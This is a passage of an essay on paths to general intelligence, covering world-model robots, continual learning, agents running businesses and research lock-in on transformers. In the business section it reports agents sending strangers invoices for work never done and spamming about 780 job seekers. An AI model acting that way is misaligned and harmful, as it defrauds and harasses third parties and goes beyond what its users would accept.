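Zholus and colleagues warn that the table is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two kinds of model had different goals and training. They suspect that the text-driven models failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data, which consists mostly of picking things up and putting them down. If so, the old complaint about narrow pattern recognition applies to these models too. But LeCun's kind of model did worse on the longest task, although it is supposed to be good at planning.

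A method published in November got further on a cheaper arm. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) keeps V-JEPA 2's encoder but replaces the distance to the goal with a learned score. After further training on 200 recordings from the same arm, the robot completed 85 of 100 simple tasks from a photograph, and 94 from a typed instruction. Given four instructions in a row, it finished 11 of 15 sequences, close to the 11.7 expected if mistakes were independent (0.94⁴ ≈ 78%). At the same rate, a 20-step chore would succeed only 29% of the time, unless the robot could notice its mistakes and try again.

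AMI Labs has shown less. LeCun told the Singapore Economic Development Board that its prototypes already have "some level of common sense", but in September the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle found current world models brittle.

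### A dispute within deep learning

LeCun criticizes language models, but his alternative, the JEPA, is also a deep learning system. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are transformers trained by gradient descent, as language models are. The robot version is also autoregressive, so its prediction errors build up over long plans, a problem LeCun raises as an objection to language models. Zholus and colleagues reduced this buildup by training their model on longer chains of its own predictions.

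JEPAs also improve with scale much as language models do. Zholus and colleagues could predict the error of their two largest models from the results of smaller ones. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, to reach around an obstacle after about 10²¹, and to push an object after about 10²². The fit used to predict the errors also implies that the model is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its present data and training, so more computing power alone may not improve it much.

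A generally intelligent machine built by AMI Labs would refute the view that text prediction and reinforcement learning are enough, and would also show that deep learning can produce general intelligence. LeCun therefore disagrees with Marcus about whether designers need to build in symbols, and with OpenAI and Anthropic about what the networks should learn from.

### House cats and driverless cars

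In July 2026 the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of general intelligence. LeCun disagreed, citing robots and house cats. He has argued for years that no machine handles the physical world as well as a cat, which can jump onto a cluttered shelf it has never seen before.

The evidence on robots from the end of 2026 supports LeCun. The experiments above took place at a table, with one arm and a few objects, and the robots still failed often. Companies may have better robots than the published ones, but housework involves far more objects, longer tasks and people who get in the way.

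Self-driving cars are weaker evidence for LeCun's argument. Kahn quotes him as saying that we lack "level-five self-driving cars", which is true but sets a very high standard, because a level-five car could drive anywhere a person can. Waymo's taxis are level four, which means they drive themselves only within limits, such as a particular part of a city. Within those limits they carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so deep learning can handle at least one difficult physical task in public. LeCun's stronger point is that people learn more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's software has driven billions of miles in simulation.

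Wilson's claim depends on what common sense includes. If it means answering questions and solving unfamiliar problems on a screen, there is a good case that a system that wins at games without instructions and proves theorems has it. The ordinary idea of intelligence also includes finding one's way around a strange kitchen, and nobody has shown a machine that does this reliably. But general intelligence can't require physical skill, because someone who is completely paralysed can still be generally intelligent. The robots' failures are good evidence of a gap in what AI systems can learn, but weaker evidence that the systems lack intelligence at the tasks they do well.

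Robots trained LeCun's way also fail, so the failures are not unique to language models. Much of the difficulty may come from the shortage of data about movement. RoboJEPA's collection has only 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, less time than a two-year-old has spent awake.

### Sutton's objection from experience

Sutton would not be satisfied with more video. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. The argument runs roughly as follows:

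1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system without a goal lacks something essential.
2. An intelligent agent tries an action, sees what happens, and changes its behaviour accordingly.
3. A language model learns what a person would say next. Predicting a word does not change anything in the world, so it does not count as a goal in the relevant sense.
4. Once the model is in use, its weights are fixed, and it cannot learn from what happens to it.

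Sutton thinks language models may turn out to be another example of the mistake he warned about in his bitter lesson, because they depend on knowledge that people have already written down. Others often quote the lesson in favour of language models, since the models use so much computing power. Sutton would rather start from animals, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

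The third step describes text prediction well but leaves out reinforcement learning, which gives a model both a goal and consequences. An agent that writes code until the tests pass, for example, is pursuing a goal. However, developers choose the goal and the consequences, and the "world" is usually a set of exercises with a checker. The first step is partly a choice of definition, since a system that could answer any scientific question correctly would matter enormously whether or not it had any goals.

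The fourth step is harder to answer, and it also applies to LeCun's models. V-JEPA 2 learned from videos of other people's actions, and its weights do not change while the robot works, so if the arm drops a box ten times, the eleventh attempt starts from the same knowledge as the first. LeCun and three colleagues at New York University have begun to work on this. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes their method, which lets a world model respond during planning to surprises such as changed lighting or an object that is lighter than expected.

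### Why networks forget

The obvious solution is to keep training a model while people use it. Researchers call this continual learning, and its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

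A unit with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. Now it must learn to give 0 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is 0, gradient descent changes only w₁, which falls from 1 to 0. The unit then gives the correct output for (1, 0), but it gives 1 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks. Alternating between the two examples during training would reach those weights, because each error on the old task would push w₂ up. Training only on the new example never reaches them, because nothing in that example shows that the old task still matters.

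One remedy is therefore to mix old examples with new ones, which developers can do when they train a new version of a model. Doing this after every conversation takes a lot of computation, and the collection of old examples keeps growing. Another remedy is to make the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change, but this makes the model less able to learn new ones. A company that updated its model from daily use would also have to recheck it after every update, since a user could teach it something false or dangerous.

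### Whether notes can do the same work

Defenders of language models reply that the weights needn't change. A model can keep a long history in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) and write notes for later, much as people keep diaries or accounts.

Part of this reply is clearly right. GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights, and it did much better once the harness preserved its reasoning. It learned from experience by any ordinary standard, at least for the length of a game.

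A café in Stockholm shows what can go wrong over a longer period. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of the café with a budget of $21,000. The agent, called Mona, arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 and spending of over $16,000 in roughly the first month, though some of the spending may have been set-up costs.

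Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the context window. A stock list, which human managers also need, would have prevented that. The café case is therefore good evidence that a long context alone is not a dependable memory, but it does little to show that an agent's weights have to change.

A person who has learned something doesn't need to reread the whole day before each action, but an agent that relies on a record of its past may have to process a large amount of text repeatedly. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent processed 320.7 million input tokens in 24 hours while using its tools 1,129 times. That is about 284,000 tokens per tool use, presumably because the harness repeatedly sent much of the same history.

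Notes also preserve facts better than skills. An agent can write down that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays, but nobody becomes a good swimmer by reading a manual. Some office work also depends on skills that are hard to write down. An editor who has spent a year at a magazine develops a sense of what suits it, but could put only part of that into words. For such work, notes are probably a poor substitute for learning.

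### Agents with a business to run

Running a business combines most of these demands, since it has a clear goal, takes a long time and depends on other people. The best models do it well in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. A model with fixed weights can therefore stay organised over a year of simulated time.

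AI models have done much worse at running real businesses. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a small iPhone app for a day. It made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the time looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the company cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Almost every model paused itself for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. A model that tries to follow that instruction by billing strangers has a goal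 of sorts, but a very poor grasp of what its users would accept.

Andon Labs ran a more careful test at the end of November. Three of the newest models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. They could advertise but not contact strangers directly. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports the result for each business, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the revenue.

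| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models, so all three models did worse than if they had left the money in the bank. The ranking is misleading because Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable found real customers, including builders who needed energy reports for permits, but one of its businesses, which printed funeral programmes, took in $338 from two sales and still lost $503.

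Few people would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, and Andon Labs had no human competitors to compare Fable with. The closest human benchmark is for advertising. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically turn about 4%. Fable did worse, but not by enough to suggest that it lacks intelligence.

These experiments also can't show how much fixed weights limited the agents, because even a person can't learn much of a trade in three days. A better test of Sutton's objection would keep an agent in the same job for a year, let it take unlimited notes, and compare its work in the first and last months.

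## Whether AI research is locked in to one method

The models behind the 2026 proofs, the agents that ran businesses and V-JEPA 2's robot planner all use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, and nearly all such systems run on graphics chips or similar hardware. Researchers may have settled on this combination because nothing better exists. But its early success also attracted money, chips and people, and an alternative without those would look worse than it is. If that advantage is why researchers settled on it, deep learning could keep improving and still be a poor route to general intelligence.

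### Transformers and graphics chips

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It is a stack of similar layers, each with two main parts. One part, attention, moves information between tokens. In "The cup fell because it was wet", the layer scores how relevant each earlier word is to "it", turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information it holds about each word. If "cup" gets a weight of 0.8, the result for "it" is mostly information about the cup. The other part is a small ordinary network that processes each token separately.

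Earlier language networks usually processed one token at a time, so they couldn't start on the thousandth token until they had finished the 999th. In training, a transformer processes all of them at once by multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers developed for video games, do this quickly because they carry out thousands of simple calculations side by side. But attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

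### How a worse method can win

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that researchers in a mature field share a paradigm, an achievement so convincing that it becomes their model of a good problem and a good solution. Most of them do "normal science", which extends the paradigm and fills in its details. Results that the paradigm can't explain accumulate until the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new one. Kuhn saw value in commitment to a paradigm, because researchers who trust one push it far enough to find out where it fails. But he thought supporters of rival paradigms judge success by partly different standards, which makes their disputes slow to settle.

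In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) point out that people hailed symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning in turn as the start of a new age, and that each was later superseded. They think a dominant paradigm looks final because its supporters talk about what it can do, most researchers are busy using it, and its successor often becomes obvious only afterwards. This is a good reason for caution, but a few past replacements don't show that deep learning will be replaced too.

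The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in the 1980s how a market can settle on the worse of two technologies without anyone making a mistake. His models assume increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose method A gives a new adopter a benefit of 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, and method B gives a benefit of 8, plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B.

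| Earlier adopters | A pays | B would pay with as many adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 23 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |

The first newcomer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 8 from B and chooses A. The second compares 11 with 8, because nobody has adopted B yet, and also chooses A. So does everyone after that. After ten adopters, A's payoff is 20, while B's would have been 38 if they had all chosen it.

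No single researcher now has a reason to be the first to leave A, because the first to switch to B would get 8 instead of 20, a loss of 12. The second would lose 9, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The fifth would break even, and everyone after that would do better with B. A funder could move the field to the better method by covering the early losses, which total 30.

In Arthur's best-known version, adopters have different tastes and arrive in random order, so early luck can decide which technology wins. Economists often illustrate lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. Lock-in is similarly hard to show in AI, because nobody can observe how well a rival method would have worked if researchers had chosen it.

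### Chips, money and careers

Hardware is the clearest source of increasing returns in AI. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which deep learning requires. Specialised machines mostly favoured the logic languages of symbolic AI. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers adopted GPUs, which were developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

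Computer hardware now favours deep learning, as it once favoured symbolic AI. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, described how hard it was to train capsule networks, a design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, whose makers had optimised them for standard networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers.

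This doesn't prove that capsule networks would have succeeded on better chips, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that don't yet exist, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

Funding also tends to go to the dominant method. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) summarises an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative alive, because those who maintain the alternative bear the cost while the benefit goes to whoever needs it later. Public funders could support alternatives, but their budgets are small compared with those of the large technology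 companies.

Training and publishing add to the lock-in. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, points out that graduate students spend years mastering existing methods, which makes it hard to switch, and that reviewers trained in those methods judge the papers that propose new ones. When symbolic AI was dominant, students had to learn LISP and Prolog, languages in which neural networks were awkward to write.

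Benchmarks can reinforce the dominant method or help alternatives gain recognition. A commentary in Fortune (2025) criticized companies with reasoning models for all showing off results on the same kinds of mathematics and programming tests. If everyone competes on what current models do best, the strengths of other methods go unmeasured. But the ImageNet benchmark let three people from Toronto prove in a single contest that an unfashionable method was better. ARC has likewise given symbolic programs and tiny networks a place to compete.

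### Has the field narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used a program to identify topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear together. After they removed uninformative topics, 557 remained.

They then calculated diversity in three ways. The first measure depends only on how evenly papers are spread across topics. An example is the sum of each topic's squared share, which is higher when papers are more concentrated. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one topic with 70% of papers and three with 10% each give 0.52. The second measure depends only on how different the topics are from each other, and the third combines both.

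On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The second mostly levelled off earlier. Some checks with other methods showed a slight decline at the end. So the study found that AI research had stopped becoming more diverse, a weaker finding than the "narrowing" in its title. Deep learning's rise at first broadened the field, as researchers applied it to new subjects.

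Companies studied a narrower range of topics than other institutions, and their papers received roughly twice as many citations, even after adjustment for topic and year. Several leading American universities, which often work with companies, also had some of the narrowest ranges. These findings are consistent with companies steering the field, but Klinger and colleagues say their data can't establish cause.

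More importantly here, the study ends before ChatGPT's release and counts topics rather than methods. If researchers in vision, medicine and language all switch to transformers, they will be using the same method on different topics. A count of topics could miss this kind of concentration, which is the kind critics worry about.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined whether a field's size alone makes it harder for new ideas to get attention. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The most-cited 1% of electrical engineering papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Across all subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings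 was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans also used a score that is positive when later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it built on, a sign that the new paper has replaced the older work. The share of papers with a positive score fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, and that new ideas arriving too fast crowd each other out.

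*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses another explanation. A small field may explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, and then grow because those ideas are good. In that case, concentration would be a result of success. The analysis found that a field's size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but could not rule out this explanation.

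Large fields can still change quickly when a new idea is easy to test. A blog post about the study, also called *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), gives deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples. The transformer is another, since it came from a large field and took over within a few years. Lock-in is therefore a bigger danger for ideas that need years of work before they show any advantage, as neural networks did.

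### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

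Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If some also skipped the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of fewer than 475 people. The question was whether current approaches would be enough, so someone who expected transformers to reach AGI with one added method for long-term memory could also have answered "unlikely".

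Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. That view also looks less plausible now that GPT-6 Astra has solved most of First Proof's research problems in ordinary mathematical prose. The panel was more accurate about weaknesses. The Decoder reports that its list included the inability to learn continuously, and current models still can't do this.

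Arthur's model explains how a field can concentrate on an approach that most of its members expect to fall short, since each person does better by joining the majority. But many researchers may have aims other than AGI. van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and language models can be useful for that whether or not they lead to AGI.

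### Did OpenAI set the field back?

François Chollet made the most specific accusation of lock-in, telling Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed OpenAI's secrecy, which he said had led other leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and the excitement over ChatGPT, which he said had drawn money and people away from everything except language models. He called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. TechRadar made the accusation the subject of an article in October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

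Chollet was right that companies became more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or how the company had trained it. But at least one important secret didn't last long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results. Other unpublished ideas may have stayed secret for longer, but outsiders can't know how many.

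Chollet's description of language models as an "off-ramp" has held up less well. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, he also said in the interview that existing methods had reached a plateau. Yet o3 did well on his own test only six months later, and newer models have done much better. In his defence, these systems do more than predict text, since they reason at length or write and test programs, and Chollet had long recommended combining deep learning with a search for programs. But companies developed these systems by building on language models, which therefore led to much of what he wanted.

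His point about money is harder to judge because the boom also made the field larger. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers work on alternatives before a boom, and 100 of 1,000 do afterward. Their share falls from 30% to 10%, but their number more than triples. Investors have also put about a billion dollars into AMI Labs, which might have struggled to raise that much before ChatGPT. Chollet's figure of five to ten years depends on what the diverted researchers would have discovered, which nobody knows.

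### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus objects less to OpenAI than to everyone else following it. In his 2024 post *Generative AI as Shakespearean tragedy*, he called the result an "intellectual monoculture" with no alternative "nearly as well-funded". In an August 2025 interview with Fortune, he attributed the boom to "crowd psychology" and recalled his 2022 argument that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He also told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

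AI has not hit a wall since that interview. Systems have improved sharply on the Remote Labor Index and proved famous conjectures. There is more support for diminishing returns. Jensen and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that formula, increasing spending from $1 billion to $10 billion brings the same improvement as increasing it from $1 million to $10 million. Each additional dollar brings less improvement, but progress continues as long as the budget keeps multiplying. Marcus and Altman could both be right about this pattern and still disagree about whether to keep increasing spending.

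However, continued progress does not refute the charge of monoculture. In Arthur's example, A's payoff doubles from 10 to 20, but the alternative would have yielded 38. Marcus weakened his case by tying it to a prediction that progress would stall, because the field could be locked in to one method whether or not progress stalls.

Defenders of the field have a better reply, which is that neural networks themselves displaced an earlier dominant method. Neural networks survived the years after *Perceptrons*, when funding was scarce, because a few people kept working on them, and they became dominant once the hardware was ready. But even after backpropagation was popularised, it took 26 years to reach the ImageNet result, and nobody knows how many other good ideas were abandoned in the same period.

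Winning also cost less then, when Krizhevsky and his colleagues needed only two graphics processors. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3 in 2020. A small group with a better idea can still win a contest that limits hardware, such as ARC Prize, but the group can't show on its own that the idea works at the size of a leading language model.

### Rival architectures

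Companies and universities have built many alternatives to the standard transformer. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. It processes text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Gu and Dao had to write special software to make it run fast on GPUs, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. Because a fixed summary can't hold everything, Mamba may lose a number from a long telephone directory that a transformer could still retrieve.

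In 2024 a team at NVIDIA compared Mamba with the transformer, using models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Mamba matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but lagged on those that required copying or learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with mostly Mamba layers and a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. In 2025 Alibaba and Moonshot released models that also replaced most of their attention layers with ones that need less computation. MiniMax, another Chinese company, went back to full attention that year because its more efficient design had looked just as good in small tests but did worse on complicated reasoning at a larger scale.

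These examples count against a strict lock-in to transformers. Rival architectures can use much of what people built for transformers, including the training data, the tests and most of the software. In Arthur's terms, adopting A also raises the payoff of B. If each adopter of A added 2 to B's payoff, the fourth newcomer would choose B, because its payoff would be 14 and A's would be 13.

But the rivals that benefit most are similar to transformers. Mamba is a neural network that learns to predict the next token by gradient descent, so its results are little evidence about methods that don't use gradient descent or don't train on text. The leading text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token, use transformers internally and run well on chips optimised for transformers. This weakens the concern in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) that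 such chips will hold back text diffusion.

Jensen and colleagues list six more distant possibilities, including neurosymbolic systems, embodied AI and neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells work. Developers have already combined some of these with language models, as Frieder did for ARC. Borrowing the best ideas from other approaches makes the current method harder to replace, but it also means the field loses less by keeping it.

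### Why researchers can't see the higher hill

Mabrok compares science to gradient descent. Researchers make the small changes that help most, and may get stuck at a local optimum. He defines a field as stuck when no small change to current methods brings much improvement, but a very different method would be better.

Working on current methods can show whether small changes still improve them, but not whether a completely different method would do better. Suppose a design scores 10 and every small change lowers the score. More experiments near that design would give the same results whether 10 is the best possible score or a completely different design could score 15.

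Deep learning doesn't meet the first condition either, because small changes still bring large improvements. It may be heading toward a local optimum, but it hasn't reached one. The comparison with gradient descent is also more encouraging than Mabrok suggests. Minsky and Papert expected large neural networks to get stuck in local optima, and they were wrong, probably because a network with billions of weights can nearly always improve in some direction. A research field can also change in many directions at once. Mabrok is probably right that better methods exist, but that is true of almost any technology and doesn't help researchers find them.

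Comparing methods at several sizes, with equal computing power, data and effort, would give better evidence. Suppose method A makes errors on 50% of a test at the smallest size, and its error rate falls by a tenth with each tenfold increase in computing power. Method B starts at 70% but falls by a fifth each time. After two increases, A is still ahead, with 40.5% against 44.8%, but after three, B is ahead, with 35.8% against 36.5%. A tester who looked only at the smaller sizes would reject the better method, so the rate of improvement matters more than the early scores. In 2022 researchers at Google compared ten designs this way and found that the best one could change with size.

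A fault that persists through every increase in scale would also be evidence of lock-in, especially if a different method fixed it with few resources. Continual learning is the obvious candidate. If a small system of another kind could spend a year learning a job without forgetting what it knew before, while much larger transformers still could not, that would be strong evidence that a better method exists. The case for lock-in would become much weaker if funders gave several very different methods serious budgets for ten years and all of them fell behind.

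### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could make such tests easier. Much of the work of trying an unusual method is writing software, and a model that programs well can write the code that capsule networks lacked. Its training data also covers neglected methods that few living researchers know how to use. A company with thousands of these systems could solve Arthur's problem by assigning some of them to method B and accepting the early losses, which no individual newcomer would do.

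The same systems could also make lock-in worse. They learned from papers and code in which the dominant methods appear far more often than any others. Reinforcement learning rewards them for results that a program can score quickly, and a small improvement to a transformer is much easier to score than an idea that might need ten years of work. If they also write far more papers than people do, Chu and Evans's results suggest that readers will rely even more on the work they already know. A company that earns its money from transformers also has an obvious reason to use these systems to improve its transformers.

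The evidence so far suggests AI is better at following a research direction than at choosing one. Alpöge chose the initial direction for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Astra's own research plans at Epoch AI were not good enough to use. If people choose the direction, AI could still help a neglected method catch up quickly, but somebody would have to pay for the large training runs needed to show that the method works at scale.
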